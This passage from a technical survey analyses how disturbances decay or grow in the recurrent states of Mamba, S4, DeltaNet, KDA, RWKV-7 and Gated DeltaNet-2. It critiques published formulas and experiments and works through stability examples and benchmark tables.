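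| 0.9 | 6,579 | 658 | 66 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 151 | 15 | 1.5 |

A disturbance can therefore last longer in a head with a low value on the map than in one with a high value. It takes 151 tokens to fall by half in a head with a value of 0.01 and $\Delta = 0.001$, but only 66 in a head with a value of 0.9 and $\Delta = 0.1$.

*Infrared Universality of Collective Dynamics across Transformer and State-Space Architectures* (2026) computes eigenvalues for complete blocks of Mamba-370M, which takes the step sizes into account. It uses the Jacobian matrix of a Mamba block's outputs with respect to its inputs over a whole sequence. Later tokens cannot affect earlier ones, so this matrix is block triangular, and its eigenvalues are those of its diagonal blocks. Each diagonal block relates a token's input to the same token's output. A token's influence on later tokens is in the off-diagonal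 blocks, which do not affect the eigenvalues, so this spectrum does not measure memory across tokens.

### State size and long texts

Lu and colleagues wanted to know why Mamba fails on texts much longer than its training sequences, which were typically about 2,000 tokens long. They blame the size of the state. Their Theorem 4.2 considers a fixed diagonal transition matrix whose eigenvalues are spread evenly between $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$. As the text grows, the expected squared length of the state approaches that of a single input's contribution multiplied by

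$$\frac{1}{2(\lambda_{\max}-\lambda_{\min})}\,\ln\frac{1-\lambda_{\min}^2}{1-\lambda_{\max}^2}$$

This formula can't be quite right. If all the eigenvalues are close to zero, the state is just the newest input and the factor should be 1, but the formula gives 0. For uncorrelated inputs the factor is the average of $1/(1-\lambda^2)$, which works out as

$$\frac{1}{2(\lambda_{\max}-\lambda_{\min})}\,\ln\frac{(1+\lambda_{\max})(1-\lambda_{\min})}{(1-\lambda_{\max})(1+\lambda_{\min})}$$

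For eigenvalues between 0 and 0.99, the published formula gives 2.0 and the corrected one gives 2.7. Both values grow without limit as $\lambda_{\max}$ approaches 1, so the paper's warning about very slow modes still holds. Its other warning, that very small eigenvalues make the state vanish, does not follow.

Lu and colleagues also measured the state of Mamba-2 1.3B. On mathematical texts, the largest state norm in any layer rose from 131 at 1,000 tokens to 1,331 at 8,000, then stayed near 1,150 up to 64,000. On books from the PG-19 collection, it rose from 159 to about 1,240. One would expect the norm to level off with eigenvalues below 1, but not to rise so quickly. If the inputs and step sizes keep the same statistics, doubling the length of the text can at most double the typical norm, yet the norm grew fivefold between 2,000 and 4,000 tokens of mathematical text. Accumulation in slowly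 decaying modes cannot alone explain this growth, so the inputs or the step sizes must also have changed.

To repair the model, Lu and colleagues gave each layer a scaling factor for $A$, which they chose using 20 sample texts of the target length. They compared this with MambaExtend, an earlier method that scales $\Delta$ instead. The table gives perplexity on PG-19.

| Model | Scaled | 2,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
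|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba 1.4B | nothing | 9.67 | 17.46 | 444 |
| | $\Delta$ | 4.69 | 3.55 | 1,648 |
| | $A$ | 5.31 | 6.88 | 19.1 |
| Mamba 2.8B | nothing | 8.66 | 91.4 | 509 |
| | $\Delta$ | 4.25 | 5.25 | 60.0 |
| | $A$ | 4.44 | 8.94 | 40.0 |
| Mamba-2 1.3B | nothing | 9.52 | 116 | 1,479 |
| | $\Delta$ | 4.34 | 5.00 | 27.5 |
| | $A$ | 4.38 | 3.28 | 4.72 |

Scaling $A$ works better at 64,000 tokens, but scaling $\Delta$ works better at 16,000 in both original Mamba models. Calibration also roughly halves perplexity at 2,000 tokens, where length was not a problem. This unexpected gain makes the comparison between the two calibrated versions more trustworthy than the comparison with the unchanged model.

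Scaling $A$ or $\Delta$ by the same factor has the same effect on how a disturbance decays, because the decay depends only on the product $\Delta A$. But Mamba writes $\Delta B u$ to the state, so scaling $\Delta$ also changes the strength of each write. With a steady input $u$, a state entry settles near $Bu/|a|$, which depends on $A$ but hardly on $\Delta$. Scaling $A$ therefore controls the size of the state more directly, which fits Lu and colleagues' explanation.

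Better perplexity on long texts does not mean that the state remembers for longer. In a simpler test, Lu and colleagues multiplied $A$ by 2 or 3 in every layer, which makes every disturbance fade two or three times as fast. This kept the perplexity of Mamba-2 2.7B from exploding. (For the calibrated versions the direction is less clear, since captions in the paper describe the factor as multiplying $\log A$, which would raise each decay rate to a power.)

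Slower decay can also lower perplexity. In *Mamba with Hierarchical Memory*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) modified Mamba-2 to adjust $\Delta$ using its own hidden states, in order to suppress decay. Its average perplexity across five context lengths was 13.0, compared with 13.7 for LongMamba, which filters out tokens, and 6,606 for the original model. But on LongBench, a set of tasks with long documents, it scored 9.6, above the original's 7.1 but below LongMamba's 13.7. Wang and colleagues argue that a state of fixed size must eventually confuse different histories, even if nothing in it decays.

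### Layers 16 and 17 of Mamba-130M

Yamamoto, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times*, examined both decay rates and step sizes in a model with 24 layers, numbered from 0. They compared each layer's average step size at a word with the time that 181 people took to read the word in ten English stories. Layer 17 predicted reading times best, explaining 18% of the variance. Layer 16 explained 14%, and no other layer explained more than 8%.

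In most layers the step size rises at the start of a sentence, which clears part of the layer's state. In layers 16 and 17 the step size changes much less at sentence boundaries and tends to fall as the story goes on. A disturbance late in a story should therefore last longer in these two layers than an early one.

Layers 16 and 17 also have unusual decay rates. Across the whole model, the values of $e^{-|a|}$ cluster near zero, but these two layers have a larger share near 0.5. The cluster near zero could come from initialization, since 14 of Mamba's 16 default starting values are already below 0.05. The values near 0.5 correspond to a decay rate of about 0.69, and the slowest starting rate is 1, so training must have slowed these modes down.

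The slower rate alone lengthens the half-life only modestly, from 69 tokens to 100 at $\Delta = 0.01$. The weaker response to sentence boundaries could matter much more. Suppose that $\Delta$ is 0.01 except at the first token of each 20-token sentence, where it is 1. Over 100 tokens, a mode with $e^{-|a|} = 0.5$ then retains 1.6% of a disturbance, compared with 50% if $\Delta$ stays at 0.01. These step sizes are hypothetical, but they show why comparing two layers' spectra without their step sizes can miss most of the difference between the layers.

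Yamamoto and colleagues then tested whether the model needs these layers to remember. They put a six-digit number at the start of a text, followed it with filler sentences and asked for the number at the end. The texts were 600 to 1,000 tokens long, with 1,000 examples of each length. They set $\bar B$ to zero in one layer at a time so that the layer's state stayed empty. Accuracy dropped notably for layers 0, 7, 13, 16 and 17. Without layer 17 the model never gave the right number, even at 600 tokens, and without layer 16 it was right only around 10% of the time at 800 tokens.

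This is weaker evidence about persistence than it looks, because emptying a layer's state also removes its memory of the last few words. Removing layer 0 also did as much damage as removing layer 17, and Yamamoto and colleagues note that these layers may simply be essential for processing text. Placing the number just before the question would help tell the two explanations apart. The link to human reading is also uncertain, because layers 16 and 17 did not stand out on a second, eye-tracking dataset.

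### Rounding errors

Rounding disturbs a model at every token and in every layer. Halloran and colleagues, who proved that small errors cannot grow exponentially within a Mamba block, compared ordinary 32-bit precision with two 16-bit formats, FP16 and BF16. They measured the accuracy of Mamba models with 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many school and university subjects. For each model, they averaged the absolute change in accuracy over prompts with zero, one, three and five worked examples.

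| | FP16 | BF16 |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.10 points | 0.48 points |
| Pythia | 0.13 points | 0.41 points |

The Pythia models are transformers trained on the same text as Mamba. They have no recurrent state in which errors could build up, so the similar figures suggest that errors do not grow uncontrollably in Mamba's state. Some models shifted more than the averages, with BF16 changing accuracy by more than a point in one Mamba model and two Pythia models. After fine-tuning with reduced precision and small trainable add-on matrices, the average shifts were 0.10 and 0.18 points in Mamba, compared with 0.14 and 0.28 in Pythia.

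Accuracy is an imprecise measure of what happens to the state. A model can change many answers while barely changing its score if about as many become correct as become incorrect. This is especially likely when a model is mostly guessing, as models this small often do on MMLU. The test also rounds weights and activations throughout the network, so it doesn't isolate the effect on the recurrence.

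The effect of rounding on persistence depends on which number the software rounds. BF16 keeps eight significant binary digits, so rounding $\Delta$ changes it by at most 0.4%, and a time constant of 1,000 tokens stays between 996 and 1,004. But if a program stored the decay factor in BF16, it would round every value above about 0.998 to exactly 1, and a mode with a factor of 0.999 per token would never fade. Halloran and colleagues describe rounding the layer's inputs and step sizes, which barely affects persistence.

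### Influence scores

Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model*, calculated an influence score for every token in every layer of three Mamba models. Apart from small differences in indexing, the score of token $k$ is

$$I_k = \sum_{j\ge k}\left\|\,C_j\left(\prod_{i=k+1}^{j}\bar A_i\right)\bar B_k\right\|$$

Each term is the effect on output $j$ of a disturbance equal to $\bar B_k$, and the score is the sum of these effects over the rest of the text. Mabrok and Zafari compute the score from the matrices that the model produces in an ordinary run, without injecting any disturbance.

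The sum mixes strength with duration. An effect that starts at 10 and shrinks by 10% per token scores 100 on a long text, and so does one that starts at 1 and shrinks by 1% per token. Unlike the formula, the algorithm uses the absolute values of $B$ and $C$, so contributions that would cancel in the real output add up. It also leaves the step size out of the write, so a token that barely changes the state can still get a high score.

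In all three models, the last third of the layers scored between 6.3 and 11.4 times as high as the first third. This may reflect larger values of $B$ and $C$ in the later layers, and need not mean that disturbances last longer there. Tokens the model generated scored, on average, 0.75 to 0.97 times as high as tokens in the prompt. The formula tends to give early tokens higher scores because they have more later outputs to affect.

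Mabrok and Zafari nevertheless conclude that Mamba favours recent tokens. In one model, they found an average score of 282 for prompts with the critical information at the end and 254 for prompts with it at the beginning. These are averages over all the tokens of different prompts, so they do not compare early tokens with late ones.

*Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (2025) gives better evidence of a preference for recent tokens, because it measures how much each token influences the last one. In Mamba the most influential tokens were close to the end, while in Pythia tokens at the beginning were influential too. Among nearby tokens, the ratio of a token's influence in Mamba to its influence in Pythia fell roughly exponentially with distance from the last token. This is consistent with exponential decay in Mamba's state, but the ratio does not give Mamba's own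 time constant because it also depends on Pythia.

### How a disturbance can outlive its mode

Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, found that short inputs can make Mamba erase most of its state. Text that happens to have this effect can cut a disturbance short. But a disturbance's effects can also continue in the states of later layers, in attention layers or in the generated text after it has faded from the state entry where it started.

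**Later layers.** While the disturbance lasts, it changes the layer's output, which in turn changes the states of the layers above. Those changes fade at the upper states' own rates. Suppose the disturbed state has a time constant of 10 tokens and a state above it has one of 1,000, with $|a| = 1$ and $\Delta = 0.001$. Assume for simplicity that the upper layer's input changes by exactly as much as the lower state. After 200 tokens, the lower state retains $2\times10^{-9}$ of the disturbance, while the upper state has changed by 0.9% of the disturbance's original size. The upper state absorbs only a small part of the disturbance, but that part makes up nearly all of what remains after a few dozen tokens.

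Hybrid models place attention layers among the recurrent ones. An attention layer stores a key vector and a value vector for each token, and these do not decay, so a disturbance that alters them can still affect a token thousands of positions later. The size of the effect depends on how much attention the later token gives to the altered position. If attention spreads evenly over 1,000 tokens, a single altered token receives 0.1% of it, and it receives far more if the later token attends to it strongly. By comparison, a recurrent mode with a time constant of 100 tokens would retain only 0.005% of a disturbance after 1,000 tokens.

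When a model generates text, each token it chooses becomes part of its input, so a disturbance that changes one token leaves a permanent record outside the state. Even a small disturbance has many chances to change a token. Suppose it initially shifts 1% of the next-token probability from some tokens to others, and the shift fades with a time constant of 100 tokens. Even if the disturbed and undisturbed runs share their random choices as far as possible, the chance that their texts differ at some point is about 63%. After that, the two runs read different inputs, and the difference between them can grow instead of fading.

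If the disturbance does not change the generated text, the text contains no record of it. Averaging over many generated texts would mix runs in which the disturbance faded with runs in which it changed the story, and the average might look like a single slow decay that occurs in neither kind of run.

### Keeping the text the same

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, studies how long a transformer's internal vectors reflect its prompt. If two prompts produce different texts, a later difference in the vectors may be a memory of the prompt or just a response to the new text. To exclude the effect of the generated text, Xiang follows both prompts with the same continuation, written independently of either, and compares the vectors token by token. Any remaining difference must come from the prompts.

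The measurement uses several continuations for each pair of prompts, because a single text might have peculiar effects. Xiang averages the vectors over windows of 16 tokens and doubles the window position from one measurement to the next, which covers short and long distances with few points. Squaring an average of noisy differences gives a positive number even when the true average is zero, and this can look like a memory that never fades. Multiplying differences from separate continuations avoids that bias.

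The same design is simpler for Mamba because both runs can also share the prompt, so they differ only in the vector that the experimenter adds to the state. Fixing the text prevents the disturbance from spreading through generated words, but the disturbance can still spread through later layers and attention.

*Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* uses a comparable setup but changes how the state rotates or decays instead of adding a vector to it. The normal and altered runs read the same book passages, and the paper compares their predictions of the same words. In some tests, the model first reads the context normally and carries its state into the altered stretch.

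### The missing injection test

No published experiment seems to have added a vector along a chosen mode of a trained S4 or Mamba model and compared the vector's decay with the predicted rate, though one may well exist. Several studies are similar, but most measure the model's behavior instead.

Wang and Reid steered models towards naming a chosen concept. Editing the recurrent state and the residual stream together raised success from 114 to 333 out of 335 trials on Mamba-2, and from 130 to all 621 on Nemotron, a hybrid. On Mamba-3, editing the state alone worked in 16 of 90 trials, and the combined edit never worked. Paulo and colleagues found that steering both at once in Mamba and RWKV-v5 changed behavior by less than the sum of the separate effects. They suggest that steering the residual stream already changes the state. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace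 Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that altering parts of the activations that respond strongly to $\Delta$ improved benchmark performance by an average of 8.27% across seven models. None of these results includes a curve showing how a disturbance decays.

*Relevant and Irrelevant* (2026) uses the most similar experimental design, but on transformers. It injects a known pattern at the first position and follows it from layer to layer. The pattern is a mixture of the network's modes, so the fitted decay rate describes the mixture rather than any single mode. A Mamba layer avoids this problem because each state entry is a mode. To inject a single mode in S4, an experimenter would first have to compute the eigenvectors of the full matrix $\Lambda - PQ^*$.

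To measure how long a disturbance lasts, an experimenter would run Mamba on a fixed text and record every step size. They would then run it again on the same text, adding a small number to one state entry at a chosen token. The entry's decay rate and the recorded step sizes give a predicted decay curve, which the disturbance in that layer's state should follow up to rounding error. A mismatch would point to a mistake in the software or in the assumed discretization rule. Nobody knows in advance how closely the change in the model's predictions will follow the curve. If the curve has a half-life of 69 tokens but the two runs' predictions still differ noticeably after 1,000 tokens, something other than the original mode is sustaining the difference.

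To find out which parts of the model carry the effect of a disturbance, the experimenter can stop at a chosen token and replace parts of the disturbed run with their undisturbed versions. Restoring only the disturbed state entry shows how much of the effect has already moved elsewhere. Restoring everything except that entry shows how much the entry still contributes. In a hybrid model, the stored keys and values have to be restored separately from the recurrent states. The short convolution in every Mamba layer also holds a few recent tokens. If both runs then generated text freely, differences in that text would add to the measured effect.

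The test should cover fast and slow state entries, several layers, and texts with different step sizes. Repeating it with the disturbance reversed in sign and with the disturbance halved would show whether the effect on the predictions is still proportional to the disturbance. The state needs to be in 32-bit precision, where a disturbance of 1% of a state entry's size remains visible for about 11 time constants. In BF16, rounding would hide it in less than one time constant.

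## The return of the low-rank term in DeltaNet, RWKV-7 and Kimi Delta Attention

Mamba-2 multiplies a head's whole state by a single number at each token, so the head cannot forget one item while keeping another. Since 2024, designers have put a low-rank term back into the transition to allow selective forgetting. In DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), this term can only shrink a disturbance. In RWKV-7 and Gated DeltaNet-2 it can also enlarge one, and researchers have seen both models' states explode on long texts.

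### Keys, values and the delta rule

These models grew out of linear attention, a form of attention without the softmax. For each token, a head computes a key $k_t$, a value $v_t$ and a query $q_t$. Its state is a matrix $X_t$ with a row for each entry of the key and a column for each entry of the value, often 128 of each. Plain linear attention adds every new pair to the state and reads the state with the query:

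$$X_t = X_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top, \qquad y_t = X_t^\top q_t$$

If all keys have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, a query equal to an earlier key returns exactly the value written with it. But in 128 dimensions, at most 128 keys can be perpendicular to each other, and with more keys than that the stored values mix. A forget gate like Mamba-2's keeps the state from filling up, but Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* that this is a crude remedy because it cannot remove only the values stored under particular keys.

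The delta rule can. Widrow and Hoff proposed it in 1960, and Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber built it into DeltaNet in 2021. DeltaNet first reads what the state holds under the new key, $X_{t-1}^\top k_t$, and then writes only the difference between that and the new value:

$$X_t = X_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t\left(v_t - X_{t-1}^\top k_t\right)^\top = \left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top\right)X_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top$$

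The key has length 1, and $\beta_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the token. At $\beta_t = 1$, the new value completely replaces the old one. The transition is the identity minus a rank-one matrix, so it has the diagonal-plus-low-rank form of S4. DeltaNet became practical for large models only in 2024, when Yang and colleagues found a way to train it in parallel along the sequence.

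As in Mamba, the transition does not depend on the state, so on a fixed text a disturbance to $X$ evolves under the transitions alone. Each of its columns $\delta$ does so separately. Splitting $\delta$ into a part along the key and a part $\delta_\perp$ perpendicular to it gives

$$\left(I - \beta kk^\top\right)\delta = (1-\beta)\,(k^\top\delta)\,k + \delta_\perp$$

The step multiplies the part of the state along the key by $1-\beta$ and leaves the rest unchanged. With 128-dimensional keys, 127 of the 128 eigenvalues are exactly 1. If the transition were fixed, most disturbances would last forever. Because the key changes from token to token, they last only until a later token's key points in their direction, so the layer has no time constant of its own. For example, an edit to the value stored under one key lasts until a later token writes to that key.

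If keys point in random directions and $\beta = 1$, each token removes on average 1/128 of the disturbance's squared length, so the typical length halves in about 177 tokens. Real keys are far from random, and a disturbance perpendicular to every key in the text does not fade.

Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues (2026) stress in *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* that a write also affects values stored under other keys that overlap with the new one. Suppose a disturbance is stored under a unit key whose inner product with the new key is 0.5. After one write with $\beta = 1$, a query with the old key returns 75% of the disturbance. Their model, KronLSTM, erases only what matches both the new key and the new value. This protects other stored content, but also disturbances. If a disturbance changes the value under $k$ in a random direction in 128 dimensions, a full-strength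 write to $k$ removes all of it in DeltaNet but on average only 1/128 of its squared length in KronLSTM.

HiPPO also erases along the direction in which it writes. That direction never changes, but the skew-symmetric part of the matrix keeps rotating other directions towards it, so every disturbance eventually fades. DeltaNet does not rotate the state, so it erases along other directions only when the text produces keys that point in them.

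### Adding decay

DeltaNet can correct individual items but cannot clear the whole state at once, so its successors combine the delta rule with a forget gate. *Linear Attention Architectures* (Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) and *FG²-GDN* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2026) each write several of these models in a common notation. The table also uses a common notation, with the state's columns multiplied from the left. Gates are numbers between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

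| Model | Transition | Most that one step can stretch a disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | $I - \beta kk^\top$ | 1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | $\alpha\,(I - \beta kk^\top)$, one gate $\alpha$ per head | $\alpha$ |
| KDA | $(I - \beta kk^\top)\,\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha)$, one gate per key channel | the largest entry of $\alpha$ |
| RWKV-7 | $\mathrm{Diag}(w) - (a\odot\kappa)\,\kappa^\top$ | can exceed 1 |
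| Gated DeltaNet-2 | $(I - k\,(b\odot k)^\top)\,\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha)$ | can exceed 1 |

In Gated DeltaNet, decay and erasure simply multiply. Take $\alpha = 0.99$ and a text that writes to the same key five times in 100 tokens with $\beta = \tfrac12$, while all its other keys are perpendicular to that one. A disturbance under the repeated key falls to 1.1% of its size. In a direction that no key touches, 37% remains. (This and the worked examples below come from the published formulas with made-up gate values, not from trained models.)

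KDA gives each key channel its own gate, and then the two operations interact. Take gates of 0.99 and 0.90, the key $k = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $\beta = 1$:

$$\bar A = \begin{pmatrix}0.64 & -0.48\\ -0.48 & 0.36\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.99 & 0\\ 0 & 0.90\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.634 & -0.432\\ -0.475 & 0.324\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 0 and 0.958, and the eigenvector for 0.958 is $(0.8, -0.6)$, perpendicular to the key. After 100 repeats of the same step, 1.3% of a disturbance in this direction survives. With the gates alone, 37% of a disturbance in the slower-decaying channel would survive.

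The erasure shortens the memory this much because it keeps the two channels in a fixed proportion. Under the gates alone, the fast channel soon decays to almost nothing, while the slow one retains 0.99 of its value per step. With the erasure, each step removes the state's component along the key. This restores the mixture $(0.8, -0.6)$, so the slow channel keeps losing content to the fast one. The decay factor is a weighted average of the gates, $0.64\times0.99 + 0.36\times0.90 = 0.958$. If the key appears only once and the gates act alone for the remaining 99 steps, 23% of a disturbance to the slow channel survives.

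Even at $\beta = 1$, one step does not quite erase a disturbance that lies exactly along the key. The gates act first and change its direction slightly, so about 4% of its length ends up in the lasting direction.

A KDA step can never enlarge a disturbance. The gates shrink every entry, and the symmetric matrix $I - \beta kk^\top$ shrinks one direction and leaves the others unchanged. The same holds for any sequence of steps, however the keys and gates change from token to token. KDA's transition is usually non-normal, like the one above, but this can't make a disturbance grow.

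### RWKV-7 and its stability theorem

RWKV-7 is a later member of the same open-source family of recurrent language models as RWKV-v5. It has a decay gate $w$ for each channel, like KDA, and also a separate erasure strength $a$ for each channel. In the notation above, its transition is

$$\bar A_t = \mathrm{Diag}(w_t) - c\,(a_t\odot\kappa_t)\,\kappa_t^\top$$

where $\kappa_t$ is a removal key of length 1, which can differ from the key used for writing. The constant $c$ is 1 in the current implementation for language modelling. The model reads the state along $\kappa$ but removes what it finds along $a\odot\kappa$. These two directions are generally not parallel.

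RWKV-7 keeps every entry of $w$ between $e^{-e^{-1/2}} \approx 0.545$ and 1. A single token therefore cannot clear the whole state, whereas in Mamba a token with a large step size can. In a channel that the erasure does not affect, a disturbance takes at least eight tokens to fall below 1% of its initial size.

Theorem 1 in the paper by Peng and colleagues covers this range of $w$, entries of $a$ between 0 and 1, and $c$ between 0 and 1.545. Under these conditions:

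- all eigenvalues of the transition are real and lie between −1 and 1;
- at most one of them is negative;
- if $a$ is the same at every step, no product of transitions, however long, can stretch a disturbance by more than $1/\sqrt{a_{\min}}$, where $a_{\min}$ is the smallest entry of $a$.

The proof changes coordinates by the square roots of $a$. With $p = \sqrt a\odot\kappa$, the transition becomes

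$$\mathrm{Diag}(a)^{-1/2}\,\bar A\,\mathrm{Diag}(a)^{1/2} = \mathrm{Diag}(w) - c\,pp^\top$$

This matrix is symmetric, and the rest of the argument resembles the one Goel and colleagues used for S4. Subtracting $pp^\top$ cannot raise any eigenvalue, so they all stay below 1. Since $p$ has length less than 1, they also stay above $0.545 - c$, which is −0.455 in the current implementation. A rank-one subtraction can make at most one eigenvalue negative.

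In the new coordinates, every step shrinks every disturbance. If $a$ is constant, the coordinates stay the same, so only one conversion into them and one back are needed. If $a$ changes, the coordinates change too, and a conversion may be needed at every token.

A two-channel example shows how a single step can enlarge a disturbance. Let $w = (0.99, 0.99)$, $a = (0.9, 0.1)$ and $\kappa = (1,1)/\sqrt2$:

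$$\bar A = \begin{pmatrix}0.54 & -0.45\\ -0.05 & 0.94\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 0.99 and 0.49, yet a single step can lengthen a disturbance. If the second channel starts with a disturbance of size 1, the step measures it along $\kappa$ but subtracts mostly from the first channel, where the disturbance is zero. The result is $(-0.45, 0.94)$, which is 4.2% longer than the original. For the worst starting direction, about $(-0.31, 0.95)$, the step adds 8.7%.

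Repeating the same step does little harm. The growth peaks at about 20% after five steps, well within the theorem's limit of 3.16 times the original size, and then the disturbance decays at 0.99 per step. Alternating between two different steps can be much worse:

| | Removal key $\kappa$ | Erasure strengths $a$ | Decay $w$ | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd tokens | $(2,1)/\sqrt5$ | (0.198, 0.792) | 0.99 | 0.99 and 0.67 |
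| Even tokens | $(1,2)/\sqrt5$ | (0.792, 0.198) | 0.99 | 0.99 and 0.67 |

Each step moves the disturbance into the direction that the next step amplifies. Every pair of tokens multiplies the disturbance by 1.078, so it is 42 times as large after 100 tokens and would exceed the largest single-precision number after about 2,400. This example adapts one for Gated DeltaNet-2 from *Stable Gated DeltaNet-2* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2026). Its values satisfy every condition of Peng and colleagues' theorem except the constant $a$, so no better proof could remove that condition.

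Peng and colleagues know that their guarantee does not cover the model they trained, in which $a$ changes with every token. They let $a$ change because this lets the model compute more, and they report no problems with it in practice. They do limit the range of negative eigenvalues, because they saw training become unstable. One of their proofs of RWKV-7's extra computational power assumes $c = 2$, which the stability theorem does not cover.

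### Training failures in Gated DeltaNet-2

In KDA, the single number $\beta$ controls both how much the model erases and how much it writes. Gated DeltaNet-2 (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) separates the two, with an erase gate $b$ for each key channel and a write gate for each value channel. It reads the state along $b\odot k$ and removes along $k$, while RWKV-7 does the reverse.

Zhang and colleagues found that training this model on sequences of 64,000 tokens often fails. They trained versions with about 1.6 billion parameters, some fully recurrent and some with one attention layer after every three recurrent ones. The loss became NaN (not a number) in three of eight pretraining runs and in four of eight runs that trained from scratch on question answering. One of those four is debatable, because they counted a failed repeat of a run that had finished with the same random seeds. All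 five runs that continued from a successfully pretrained model finished.

The state could grow out of control even in a run that finished. In one completed run, an entry of the state had reached $3\times10^{36}$, only about a factor of 100 below the single-precision limit. There was little sign of this in the loss. *It's Raw!* described a similar problem in S4, whose unstable matrices also did not show up in training.

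To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues replayed the text that had triggered one failure. They checked the state every 64 tokens and first found an overflow in one head at token 52,736. They then kept the first 64 writes and set all later ones to zero, leaving the keys and gates unchanged. The states of Gated DeltaNet and KDA decayed, but the state of Gated DeltaNet-2 kept growing with nothing being written to it, so the growth came from the transition.

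This replay is close to the injection test that seems to be missing for Mamba. The content of the first 64 tokens acts as the disturbance, and the transitions come from a trained model reading a real text. In the head examined, 90% of the transitions could stretch the state in some direction, by up to 13.5%.

Zhang and colleagues also derive the exact maximum for the erasure, leaving out decay. Let $\mu = \sum_i b_i k_i^2$ be the part of $b\odot k$ that lies along $k$, and let $\gamma$ be the length of the rest. The erasure can stretch a disturbance by at most

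$$\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{\mu^2+\gamma^2} + \sqrt{(2-\mu)^2+\gamma^2}\right)$$

The maximum equals 1 only if $\gamma = 0$, that is, when the model reads and removes along the same line. With $b = (0.9, 0.1)$ and $k = (1,1)/\sqrt2$, $\mu$ is 0.5, $\gamma$ is 0.4 and the maximum is 1.096.

Their model, Stable Gated DeltaNet-2, splits the erase gate evenly between the two sides. With $u = \sqrt b\odot k$, the transition becomes

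$$\left(I - uu^\top\right)\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha)$$

which cannot enlarge anything, for the same reason as in KDA. Goel and colleagues had repaired S4 in much the same way in 2022, by using one vector on both sides of the low-rank term. Sun and colleagues use the same square-root split in their model FG²-GDN, but for speed, because it lets them reuse KDA's fast training code.

The repair does not change the eigenvalues, because the new transition is the old one after the change of coordinates from the RWKV-7 proof. In the two-channel example without decay, both versions have eigenvalues 1 and 0.5. Products of the new transitions cannot grow, whereas products of the old ones can grow without limit, even though the eigenvalues match at every token.

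Splitting the gate means that in a channel where $b$ is close to zero, the model would hardly write anything either. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a second write, which is large only in channels that are also decaying quickly. They prove that if the state starts at zero and no value is longer than $V$, the length of the state after $T$ tokens is at most $V\sqrt{3T/2}$. For $V = 1$ and 65,536 tokens, this limit is 314.

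Stronger decay can also stabilize the original model. D-Clip caps every decay gate at 1 divided by the maximum stretch of the erasure. In the example above, the cap would be 0.912. If such steps kept recurring, even disturbances in directions that the keys never touch would shrink to 37% of their original size in about 11 tokens. The symmetric version needs no such cap, so its gates can stay close to 1.

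Benchmark results are slightly better with the repair. The first two columns give average scores on RULER, a set of long-text retrieval tasks, at 128,000 tokens. The third gives average accuracy on nine short tasks for the models with attention layers.

| Model | RULER, recurrent | RULER, with attention | Short tasks, with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 4.82 | 8.57 | 49.91 |
| D-Clip | 7.02 | 8.85 | 50.29 |
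| KDA | 9.96 | 8.20 | 50.36 |
| Stable Gated DeltaNet-2 | 11.62 | 8.78 | 50.53 |

All these scores come from one pair of random seeds. The original model also finished pretraining with those seeds, so the scores measure the quality of the trained models but do not test whether the repair prevents failures. The proof is the reason to expect that it does. KDA never had the problem, and in the recurrent setting it predicts ordinary text slightly better than either version of Gated DeltaNet-2.

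"Bounded memory" is a fair description of models that erase symmetrically, but Zhang and colleagues' failed runs rule it out for Gated DeltaNet-2. Hartl and colleagues apply the description to the whole DeltaNet family, in which they include Gated DeltaNet-2.

### RWKV-7 after twenty million tokens

RWKV-7 also reads and removes along different directions, and its state can explode too, but only on far longer texts. In *SANE*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a version with 0.4 billion parameters on sequences of 4,096 tokens, then fed it a continuous stream of mathematics and chat. The norm of the state stayed moderate at first, then grew uncontrollably. It passed $10^{19}$ near 20 million tokens, and the computation overflowed shortly afterwards.

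The state grew unevenly. Within the training length, most of its entries were below 0.1 and a few reached 10 to 20. By 528,000 tokens, isolated spots had begun to grow in some heads, and by 10 million tokens some entries exceeded 100 while the rest stayed small. Predictions had deteriorated long before the overflow.

Lin and colleagues attribute the explosion to repeated writes into the same few directions combined with amplification by the transition. They did not run a test that separates the two, such as switching off the writes. A rough calculation suggests that the transition played a large part. If it never enlarged the state, the state could grow only by adding up its writes. To reach $10^{19}$ in 20 million tokens, the average write would need a length of at least $5\times10^{11}$. Writes that large are hard to reconcile with a state whose entries rarely reach 20 within the training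 length. The explosion itself is also unlikely to have caused them, since RWKV-7 normalizes what it reads from the state before passing it on. The analysis of RWKV-7's transition shows how amplification is possible, but nobody seems to have measured it in this model.

The remedy in SANE limits the state directly and leaves the transition alone. After every 16 tokens, it replaces each entry $x$ of the state with

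$$\tau\tanh(x/\tau)$$

which hardly changes entries much smaller than $\tau$ and compresses larger ones to at most $\tau$. The model computes $\tau$ for each head from the current input, and a preset scale determines how high it tends to be. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a model for each scale from 1 to 10 and tested them on eleven sets of mathematics problems, first with no preceding text and then after 100 million tokens of it.

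| Scale | Accuracy, no preceding text | Accuracy after 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 43.88 | overflow |
| 1 | 41.53 | 37.40 |
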